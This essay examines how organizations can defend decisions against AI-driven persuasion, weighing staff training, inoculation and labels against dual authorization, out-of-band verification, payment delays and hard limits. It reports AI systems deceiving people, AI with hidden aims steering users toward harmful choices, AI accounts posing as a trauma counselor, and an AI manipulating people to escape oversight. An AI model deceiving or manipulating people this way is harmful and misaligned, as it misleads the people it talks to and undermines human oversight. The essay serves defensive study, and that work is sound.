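# Defending decisions against AI manipulation: individual judgment and collective checks

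## What can be defended: a person's beliefs or an institution's decisions

AI systems can now use conversation to change what people believe and do. Defenses against harmful uses of this ability take two broad forms. One strengthens the judgment of each person an AI might talk to, through training, warnings or software tools. The other changes how an organization makes decisions, so that persuading one person is not enough to cause harm.

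A fraud case from November 2026 involved both a person's beliefs and an institution's decisions. Federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with using AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers. According to Lewis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Stupidity*, the men allegedly took $129 million from victims including banks, hospitals and a pet-food company. In Lewis's sketch of the scheme, an employee takes a call, recognizes the chief executive's voice, hears about a confidential deal and wires millions of dollars overseas. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, notes that the fake lawyer gave the employee a reason not to ask anyone.

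The company could have taught staff that software can copy a voice and that a demand for secrecy is a warning sign. Or it could have changed the rule that let one employee release the money after one call. Under dual authorization, which requires two named people to each approve an action, the callers would have had to fool a second person. Under out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a channel the requester did not supply, the employee would have called the chief executive on the number in the company directory. Lewis remarks that apparently nobody thought to call the real boss. This is as much a criticism of the rule as of anyone's judgment, because if the company had required the call, nobody would have needed to think of it.

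In this case, people allegedly used the AI as a tool. The term "AI persuader" covers any AI system trying to change what people believe or do, whether for its own ends or someone else's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fraud and political extremism among the uses of AI manipulation, and includes the possibility that an AI system manipulates people to escape their oversight. The employee on the phone cannot tell which of these is happening, which is one reason to want defenses that don't require the employee to know.

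### Persuasion, manipulation and collective checks

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the persuader's goals are open and people change their minds only if the evidence survives their scrutiny. A manipulator avoids that scrutiny by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that the most effective manipulation works on people who do not fully realize how or why their judgment is shifting. This section relies on what these accounts share and defines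 manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect.

The definition is hard to apply in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. In a large British experiment that Simon describes, conversations with AI moved political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the models that gave more facts were more persuasive. Giving facts looks like rational persuasion, but whether it is depends on whether the facts are true and fairly chosen, which a listener can seldom check during a conversation. So a defense that relies on people recognizing manipulation runs into the dispute over its definition every time someone uses it. A rule requiring two signatures on large payments avoids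 this problem because it applies whether the request came with good reasons, bad ones or none.

That rule is a collective check, meaning any arrangement that prevents one persuaded person from bringing about the outcome alone. There are four main kinds.

- Organizational controls, such as dual authorization or separation of duties (the person who requests an action cannot also approve or carry it out), deny the persuaded person the power to complete the act.
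- Peer consultation puts the request before a colleague who was not in the conversation and may see what the persuaded person has stopped seeing.
- Professional norms forbid certain acts no matter who asks, so that a persuader must overcome an accountant's or a doctor's duty as well as their doubts.
- A deliberative body, meaning a group that hears evidence and discusses it before deciding, such as a jury, board or citizens' assembly, leaves the persuaded person with one vote and a position to defend in front of others.

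These checks differ in how strongly they bind. A payment system that requires more than one approval stops even an employee who is completely convinced. Optional consultation stops only employees who still have some doubt, so consultation is a collective check in the strict sense only where the organization makes it compulsory. The fake lawyer's advice not to ask anyone targeted the weakness of optional consultation.

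### Blocking an act without correcting the belief

If the second approver refuses the payment, the money stays where it is, but the employee may still believe that the chief executive called. This is mostly a good outcome for the company, which set out to protect the money. But a convinced employee may pressure the approver or look for a payment route that needs only one signature, and the persuader can try again with someone who already believes them.

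There is still some reason to focus on defending an institution's decisions rather than its staff's beliefs. Kristal and Davidai (2023), writing about public policy, not AI, distinguish measures that change behavior directly from educational measures that try to change hearts and minds, and judge the educational ones ineffective. If that also applies here, an organization can change an approval rule this month but would need much longer to ensure that its staff hold only true beliefs.

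However, the method works only if someone other than the persuaded person controls a step the act must pass through. Payments, software releases and drug prescriptions have such a step. Nobody has that control over another person's opinions, and few people would want to live in a society where someone did. Yet the dangers Simon lists include AI systems that steer how people vote, draw someone into a cult or encourage choices that endanger their health.

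An election is formally a collective check, because a single persuaded voter cannot decide the result, but it protects the outcome only if the persuader cannot reach many voters. Simon cites an estimate that AI conversations cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The same AI system can try to persuade millions of people separately, and adding up their votes does not remove an error they share.

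The case for overriding a private choice is weaker when the harm falls mainly on the person choosing than when an employee is spending a company's funds. A bank could require a second person's consent before a customer empties a savings account, and some customers would be better off for it, but the rule would take the decision away from the person whose money it is. For opinion and private life, the remaining defenses are therefore the person's own judgment and rules that bind the suppliers of AI systems.

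### Three routes into an institution

An AI can reach the people inside an organization from several positions, and a check that stops it in one position may be useless in another.

In the fraud case, the AI messaged staff from outside the company. An outsider first has to get someone's attention, which Simon considers harder than persuading a person who is already listening. It also has to pass as someone with a claim on the employee's time. Both requirements give a defender openings, since the company can verify the claimed identity through its own channels.

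A trusted adviser has neither problem. When staff use an AI assistant to summarize a contract or assess a supplier, they have chosen to consult it, and they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Calling the real boss does not help here, because nobody is impersonating the boss. A second signature helps little if the second signatory asks the same assistant. The assistant is then a common cause, a single influence that misleads several checkers at once. The approvals are no longer independent, because if one checker is fooled, the other is more likely to be fooled too. People also rarely double-check something they no longer notice. Fernando Barrio, who lectures in business and law at Queen Mary University of London, writes in *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, a collection of expert essays from Imagining the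 Digital Future, that AI is becoming less visible as it becomes part of the infrastructure through which institutions perceive the world.

In the third position, the AI takes part in the discussion. It may do so openly, as an agent in a team's chat channel, or as a synthetic peer, which is an AI-run account, voice or video image that passes for another person in the group. The persuader is then part of the group that is supposed to do the checking, and it can supply the second opinion or make a minority view look like the majority view.

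### Individuals or the system

People in public policy have long argued over whether to spend effort on individuals or on the rules around them, and the fullest recent debate was about subjects such as obesity, pensions and climate change. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, the behavioral scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argued that their own field had gone astray by treating social problems as the failings of individuals, an outlook they call the i-frame. The s-frame looks instead at the system of rules, norms and institutions. In their reply to critics, *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) wrote that s-frame measures change the rules of the game, while i-frame measures try to change how the players act within the existing rules. By that test, a course on spotting cloned voices belongs to the i-frame and dual authorization to the s-frame.

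Chater and Loewenstein's main analogy is between mental and physical frailty. Humans are about as vulnerable to cold and hunger as they ever were, but they live better because of technology, markets and law, and only a little because of tips on surviving outdoors. Chater and Loewenstein suspect that mental frailty works the same way. In what is close to the argument for collective checks, they point out that rivalry among scientists and the adversarial form of a trial already offset confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already thinks.

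They also cite evidence that nudges, light-touch interventions that steer choices without restricting them, have smaller effects at scale than published studies suggest. Academic journals report an average effect of 8.7 percentage points. When the economists DellaVigna and Linos pooled every trial run by two large American nudge units, 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap. In *Expectations, opportunities, and awareness*, a commentary published with the article, Newell, Vigouroux and Greenwell (2023) point out that take-up in the control groups was 17.3%, so a gain of 1.4 points was a relative increase of about 8%. They also doubt that an average over such varied interventions predicts much about any particular one. None of these trials tested resistance to an AI persuader, but they are a reason to discount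 impressive published results for any individual-level remedy until someone has run it at scale.

The more serious objection is that small remedies displace large ones. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who learned of a possible green-energy nudge became less supportive of a carbon tax. Chater and Loewenstein also describe a long history of companies promoting personal responsibility while lobbying against regulation. Similarly, a firm that has sent everyone on an AI awareness course may feel it has dealt with manipulation and leave the approval rule unchanged. An AI vendor would rather have customers taught to be careful than face limits on its product.

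In *The real world of policymaking*, Sunstein (2023) rejected the charge outright. After work on well over 2,000 regulations, he knew of no case in which an individual-level measure had stopped a systemic one. He thought individual-level measures were more likely to prompt systemic ones, since a modest measure can alert officials to a problem. On this view, the surveys show nothing about how governments actually decide. Chater and Loewenstein answered that other senior policymakers had told them of such cases. The exchange doesn't settle much, because it sets one official's experience against the reports of unnamed others. In the experiments, however, the effect disappeared once participants learned how little the nudge was likely to achieve. An organization can therefore probably run its training without weakening support for stricter controls, provided it is candid about what training does.

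Thaler (2023), in *Nudging is being framed*, objected that the two frames are unhelpful and that the argument ignores politics, because systemic policies need laws that legislators must pass. The second objection matters a good deal for national regulation of AI but much less inside a company or hospital, where management can change who approves which decisions without new laws.

Another critic, Hallsworth, thought the distinction did not hold up when examined closely. Chater and Loewenstein replied that it depends on who is being considered: a ban on cigarette displays merely nudges smokers, but it changes the rules for shopkeepers. The same applies to defenses against AI manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a language model's output. The interface helps an employee judge that output but leaves the employee's powers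 unchanged. A law requiring every vendor to build in such an interface would change the rules for vendors.

Hertwig (2023) raises the strongest objection for AI in *The real cause of our complicity*. He argues that rules lag behind technology and a digital platform can change its algorithms overnight, so people need some competence of their own until rules protect them. Hertwig calls measures that build this competence "boosts" and criticizes the whole field for fixating on human weakness. Chater and Loewenstein doubt that boosts accomplish much, although they value general education because educated voters are more likely to support good policies. Even if they are right about the average boost, Hertwig's point about timing stands. People also need their own competence where there is no institutional decision to protect, as in most of opinion and private life.

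Bingley and colleagues (2023) argued from social psychology, in *Why a group-level analysis is essential for effective public policy*, that both frames overlook groups. Group membership shapes how people think, and rules imposed from above fail when people feel shut out or regard the rules as illegitimate. For example, colleagues may share a password to get round a control they find tiresome.

By the end of the exchange, Chater and Loewenstein agreed that the two kinds of measure complement each other, but insisted that policymakers are wrong to substitute the individual kind for the other. They have since continued the argument in their book *It's on You*. In Science Friday's *Fixing Society’s Toughest Problems?* (2026), Chater discussed how he and his colleagues had helped spread the story of individual responsibility.

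The essays on AI that Imagining the Digital Future collected show a similar division. Barrio holds that resilience will remain fragile unless it becomes institutional, legal and collective. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who directs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, starts with individuals. He argues that organizations cannot be resilient unless they support the competence and autonomy of the people in them, and that AI can erode people's skills while they still feel capable. An approver who can no longer read a contract unaided can still sign it. In the worst case, the institution is captured and still follows its procedures, but whoever persuaded its key members decides the outcome.

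Each side is partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an AI persuader fools one approver in five. If a decision needs two approvers who err independently, both are fooled one time in 25, so changing the rule alone greatly reduces failures. If both rely on the same misleading assistant and fail together, the rate returns to one in five and the second approval adds no protection. Now suppose training halves each person's error rate to one in ten. Two independent approvers are then both fooled one time in a hundred, so training that halves an individual's failures cuts the pair's to a quarter.

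## How far individual judgment holds against AI persuaders

The calculation at the end of the last section assumed that an AI persuader fools one approver in five. The true rate for approvers at work is unknown and surely varies with the job. But researchers have measured how far conversations with AI move people's opinions, answers and choices, and how much training and warnings help. On the whole, the results are discouraging for anyone relying on individual resistance alone.

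### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the position. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

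The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. Some had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international contest, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. There were also professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

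| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It raised their persuasive effect by about one point, which could have been chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

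The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense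 that a partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

An organization could apply similar limits to the AI tools it controls, for example by capping the length of a recommendation or slowing the exchange, but it could not impose them on an outsider who messages an employee's own phone. The restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, compared with nearly 14 for the unrestricted one, a reduction of about 30%. It remained as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and an AI can also talk to every employee at once. Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which matters more, and they did not test a limit on the number of conversations.

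The AI's effect weakened more over months than it did with throttling. In a follow-up five to ten months later, its effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared by about four and a half months. This is reassuring for a voter who talks to a chatbot in spring and votes in autumn, but it does little for an employee who must approve a payment before the call ends. A compulsory waiting period might help that employee, but the follow-up didn't measure effects in the first days or weeks, so it can't show how long the wait would have to be.

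### False claims and hidden motives

Reasonable people disagree about the policies in those experiments, so a change of opinion was not necessarily a mistake. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used claims that were nearly all false. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects in both directions, because its safeguards rarely stopped it from arguing for the theory.

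Truth had some advantages. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory than when it argued for one (in the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points, compared with 7%). But participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

Most encouragingly, correction worked in the first experiment. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came straight after the deception and addressed exactly the claims that were false. An employee who has just spoken to a fake lawyer gets no such correction unless a colleague provides it. A second approver who spots the fraud should therefore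 probably explain what was false as well as refuse the payment, because a refusal alone leaves the employee's false belief in place and an explanation may correct it.

Developers can help too. When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them. Three other leading models of the time complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Checking facts only partly protects listeners, because an AI can also mislead by presenting only selected true statements. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o without the accuracy instruction raised belief in the theories by about 11 points.

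People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favor by about 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points with every model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people fear spreading something false would damage their reputations. If so, having to defend a decision in front of others might restrain employees even after an AI has persuaded them, although nobody in this experiment had to post anything.

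A persuader may also care more about what someone chooses than what they believe. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each participant consulted either a neutral AI, an AI with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, or an AI with the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. In emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative AI, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In financial problems, they switched in about 60% of cases with either manipulative AI. The rate for the neutral AI is reported as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results section, but the gap is large either way.

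Giving an AI manipulative tactics as well as a hidden aim made no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. But the tactics did make the AI easier to catch. In financial problems, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the AI used them, compared with 13.2% when it only had the hidden aim. So people trained to spot manipulative tactics could still miss an AI that just recommends the wrong product in a friendly way. More than three-quarters of participants in every manipulated group found their AI helpful. Each group had only about 40 people, and nobody had real money at stake.

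### Learning which assistant to trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people learn from experience which assistants to trust only if somebody tells them the right answers. Participants discussed a series of questions about science, logic and probability with an adviser. Some had an AI that was always right at first, and others had one that was always wrong. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two AIs were equally persuasive.

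Feedback did not reliably protect people. In the first experiment, an AI that had given four wrong answers in a row still talked students out of their own answer to a fifth question 61% of the time. The researchers had picked the question each student was least sure of, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students could tell that the AI was often wrong, but not whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. In a later experiment, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%).

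Workplaces differ in how much feedback people get on their decisions. Someone who pays invoices will often hear within weeks if one was fraudulent, but someone who uses an assistant to screen job applicants may never learn whether the rejected ones were better. An organization could record how its AI advice turned out and show the results to the staff who rely on it, but nobody does this for a person using a chatbot alone.

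### Training, inoculation and labels

The best field evidence on training concerns phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Employees in the trial who clicked a link saw either an error page or one of four kinds of training. The trained groups' failure rate averaged only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, which is close to the average effect of the American nudge trials described earlier. How recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

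The training helped most with emails that few untrained employees fell for. An email about a login problem fooled 3.4% of the control group and about 1% of trained employees, while one about a change to vacation policy fooled 31% of the control group and 30% to 32% of each trained group. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

A small drop in individual failure rates does little to protect an organization if an attacker needs only one failure. Suppose a phishing email reaches 20 untrained employees and fools 10% of such employees, the median in this trial. If they err independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. Lowering the individual rate by 1.7 percentage points reduces that chance to 82%.

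Part of the problem was that few employees did the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which training had no benefit and may have done harm. In a smaller follow-up to that study, emails that only warned of consequences for failing were as effective as the training. These studies didn't test resistance to a long conversation with an AI, but there is little reason to expect a standard awareness course to work better against a more capable deceiver.

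Psychological inoculation, a form of prebunking, has better laboratory results. It shows people a weakened example of a misleading message or technique and explains what is wrong with it, so that they can resist full-strength versions later. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation helped them tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything.

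The protection from inoculation fades, though. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, that followed inoculated people for about a month. A text about climate misinformation had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. (By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.) An online game had an initial effect of 0.78, which was no longer statistically significant after nine days. How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reports that protection lasts at least a week, or three months or more with brief reminders.

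Recognizing a trick when a researcher asks about it is also easier than noticing it unprompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people a 90-second video about emotional manipulation while they scrolled through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was artificial and made to test that one technique. It had no reliable effect on sharing when the posts were real or when other kinds of manipulation were mixed in. A conversation with an AI is probably more like the mixed feed. *AI Watchdog* notes that most of the evidence on inoculation comes from static media, and that nobody knows whether it works when a conversation alternates between helpful and manipulative turns.

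Labels are cheaper than training, and since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure users know when they are talking to an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written policy messages moved readers by 9.74 points on average, whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that a simple label did not reduce persuasion in conversation either. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot, which moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent one. When the label also disclosed which side the chatbot would argue, how it would argue, and that it had instructions to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

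The plain label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group knew, including the group without a label. The result is therefore weak evidence about cloned voices on the phone, where learning that the caller is an AI would expose the fraud. But a fraudster will not label the call. Disclosing a hidden purpose has the same weakness, since it depends on the honesty of whoever deploys the chatbot.

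A general warning does not need the persuader's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning before a political conversation with an AI. The warning explained that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. It cut the change in opinion by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale, without significantly lowering trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

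This warning is the most promising individual remedy so far, and an organization could start showing one like it to staff immediately. But participants read it just before a single conversation and answered questions right afterward. An employee who opens the same assistant every morning may soon stop reading the warning. Halving the average shift in opinion also does not necessarily halve the number of people who make the wrong decision, which is what matters when each person is one of two approvers.

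### Outside the laboratory

Some observers think these experiments make AI look more persuasive than it is. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, which avoids the difficulty of getting attention that Simon pointed out. In the large British experiment described earlier, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages, but that advantage matters only if people stay for the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a sustained 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

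*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships and shaping mass opinion. By that standard, Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional. The experiments suggest a higher rank, but Linch considers them contrived and notes that the donations came out of a £1 bonus. Linch also argues that if AI were as good as professionals, its effects in the world should be more visible. With moderate uncertainty, Linch gives this overall impression more weight than the experiments.

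An impression is weak evidence about covert manipulation, which leaves few traces when it succeeds. Linch also describes a case in which an AI scored lower for persuasion in the laboratory than in the field. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors ranked GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts reached the 98th percentile. The AI had posed as a trauma counselor and a rape victim, among others. Most ethics boards would forbid this in an experiment, but criminals aren't bound by their rules.

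The gap between laboratory and world matters more for some targets than for others. Simon's objection is strong for political campaigns, which must reach people who would rather do something else. It is much weaker at work, where employees read messages from strangers because it is their job and open an AI assistant because they want its advice. In the phishing trial, nearly a third of recipients clicked on a fake vacation policy during an ordinary working day. Clicking takes less thought than wiring money, but the sender had no chance to answer anyone's doubts.

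### Private decisions and the people who staff the checks

Private decisions, such as ending a friendship on a chatbot's advice, have no second approver, so they depend on individual judgment, however weak it is. Institutional checks depend on it too, because the second approver is another person with the same weaknesses, and someone has to notice that a message looks wrong before they can report it.

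The experiments offer only correlational evidence about who resists best. In Jones and colleagues' work, people who were surer of their own answer were harder to move, and true arguments beat false ones only among people who were already confident. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted best. In Costello and colleagues' work, participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade, but age and political views showed no reliable association with resistance. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

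Knowledge of the subject may protect an approver better than knowledge of manipulation, though nobody has compared the two directly. A finance manager who knows how the company normally pays for an acquisition can check a caller's story against that process. An employee who has only learned the warning signs of a cloned voice has nothing to go on if the voice shows none of them. It would also make sense for approvers to write down their own view before reading the AI's advice, so that they notice if the AI changes it.

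## Which actions should need more than one person

An organization can choose which actions need more than one person by listing those that are both harmful and hard to reverse, finding the ones that one person can complete, and adding a control to each. It cannot have two people check everything its staff do, because work would become very slow and approvers facing hundreds of routine requests a day would stop reading them.

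### Finding the actions

An action should need more than one person if it could cause harm that is hard to undo. If a persuaded employee posts a false notice on the company website, a colleague can take it down within minutes, so a check in advance may not be worth the trouble. Money sent to a criminal is much harder to get back. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), people in Singapore lost about S$411 million to scams in the first half of 2026. Police froze about S$98 million of scam proceeds in the same period, though frozen money has not necessarily been returned to victims. A company might require a second person for large payments, deleting backups, giving someone administrator rights, releasing software to every customer, and sending personal records to an outsider.

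Reading the approval policy isn't enough to find out which of these actions one person can complete. The software may let one person give both required approvals, for example by using an absent colleague's login. A manager may be able to pick a second approver who never objects, and an administrator may be able to switch the requirement off. Someone may also be able to get the same result another way, such as by using a company card or splitting a payment into small amounts.

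Senior people need the same scrutiny. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that AI developers build security that holds against their senior executives. Forethought is mainly concerned with leaders who seek power rather than leaders who have been deceived, but a control that exempts senior people fails in both cases, and also when someone impersonates them.

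### One transfer and five controls

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $2 million, due on Friday. On Thursday afternoon a payments clerk receives an email with new bank details for the supplier, then a call from a familiar voice. The caller says that auditors have frozen the old account, and that a shipment will go to another customer unless the money arrives by noon on Friday. An AI wrote the email and is making the call, and the clerk believes both.

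The story is invented, but the method is common. The Singapore Police Force describes a false change of a supplier's bank details as a prominent form of business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate business contacts or colleagues. Losses from this type of fraud in Singapore nearly tripled in a year, from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. The later figure covers 262 cases, an average of about S$219,000 each.

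Under dual authorization, the clerk's approval does nothing until the finance manager also approves. This stops the loss if the persuader has convinced only one of them. (The value of more approvers depends on the voting rule, covered in the next section.) But the clerk will sincerely say they spoke to the supplier, so the manager may hear the persuader's story from a trusted colleague. The manager should start from the contract, invoice and payment history rather than the clerk's account, and the approval screen should show that the bank details changed that day.

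Separation of duties divides a job among several people. One employee maintains the list of suppliers' bank details, another prepares payments and a third releases them, and the system prevents each from doing the others' jobs. If a caller persuades a clerk who handles payments that a supplier has a new account number, the clerk cannot enter it. This control stops a persuaded person from completing a harmful act through a series of steps that each look ordinary. It also requires different people to check different things. Whoever maintains the list must check that the account belongs to the supplier, while whoever releases the payment must check that the company owes the money, so the persuader needs a story that convinces both. Some writers on AI safety have proposed a similar division for AI developers, in which the staff who talk to a newly trained model have no other access to the company's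 systems.

A small firm may not have three people to spare, but it could still prevent whoever makes payments from changing bank details, perhaps by giving that power to the owner or an outside accountant.

Out-of-band verification is the most direct test of whether the story is true. Someone calls the supplier on the number in the signed contract, and the real account manager says that nothing has changed. The call must not go to a number in the new email, and the company should also protect its contact list, because a persuader could have gotten the supplier's phone number changed a month earlier. Preferably, someone other than the clerk makes the call, because a clerk who is already convinced may skip it or accept an excuse for why nobody at the supplier knows about the new account.

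Questioning a person who has already been convinced is a poor substitute for checking elsewhere. *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026), a speech to Singapore's parliament, describes scammers who coach victims on what to tell bank staff. The staff then hear a plausible explanation from a customer who wants the payment to go through. Singapore's major retail banks have started to use a separate channel to confirm their own calls. Their apps display a notice when the bank calls, so the customer does not have to judge the voice.

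A compulsory delay would hold the first payment to a changed account for, say, two working days, however many people had approved it. This removes the advantage of the Friday deadline. The delay is useful mainly because, in that time, the system can notify the supplier's old contact about the change, the bank can look into the receiving account, and a colleague who knows the supplier may return from leave. The company should not count on the clerk's belief fading during the delay, since the persuasion experiments described earlier measured fading over months, not days. Singapore's major retail banks already impose cooling periods when customers raise their transfer limits or change their contact details.

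If a payment is delayed, the company may owe interest or lose a discount, and a supplier that really has changed banks will be annoyed. The company can avoid most of these problems by applying the wait only to new or recently changed accounts. It can then pay the supplier's ordinary invoices at once, and a supplier planning to change banks can give notice before the next bill is due.

With a hard limit, the bank might refuse to send more than $100,000 a week to any account that the company added in the past month. Nobody at the company can waive the limit, so it works even if the persuader has convinced the clerk, the manager and the chief executive. It must apply to the week's total rather than to each payment, or the clerk could make 20 payments of $100,000. Raising the limit must also be slow, because if an executive could lift it with a phone call, it wouldn't stop anyone who could imitate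 or persuade that executive. The company will sometimes lose a genuine deal because of the limit.

Few payments warrant all five controls. In this example, calling the supplier would probably help most for the least effort, because the fraud depends on a false identity. The call would not help if the company's own AI assistant had recommended a real but worthless supplier, because that supplier would confirm its bank details. In that case, a limit on how much the company commits to any new supplier would help more.

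### Emergencies

Requiring a second person's approval sometimes causes harm by delaying urgent action. A nurse who needs a locked drug for a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for a colleague to come back from lunch, and an engineer who sees an intruder copying files should be able to cut the connection alone.

Much of this conflict goes away if stopping something takes fewer people than starting it. Anyone on the manufacturer's finance team should be able to hold the $2 million payment, even though two of them must approve its release. A persuader could exploit this by raising false alarms, but a payment held by mistake can go out the next day.

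When the urgent action is dangerous, as with the drug, an organization can let one person act in an emergency while the system immediately alerts others and requires a review. This override is a weakness that a persuader will look for, since anyone can claim an emergency. It should exist only where waiting could do more harm than acting wrongly, and the evidence of an emergency should come from somewhere other than the request. The nurse can get that evidence by looking at the patient, but the clerk has only the caller's word that the shipment is about to leave.

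### Restricting people's own money in Singapore

Checks are harder to justify when people are spending their own money, but Singapore decided that some people are so thoroughly deceived that police should be able to stop them.

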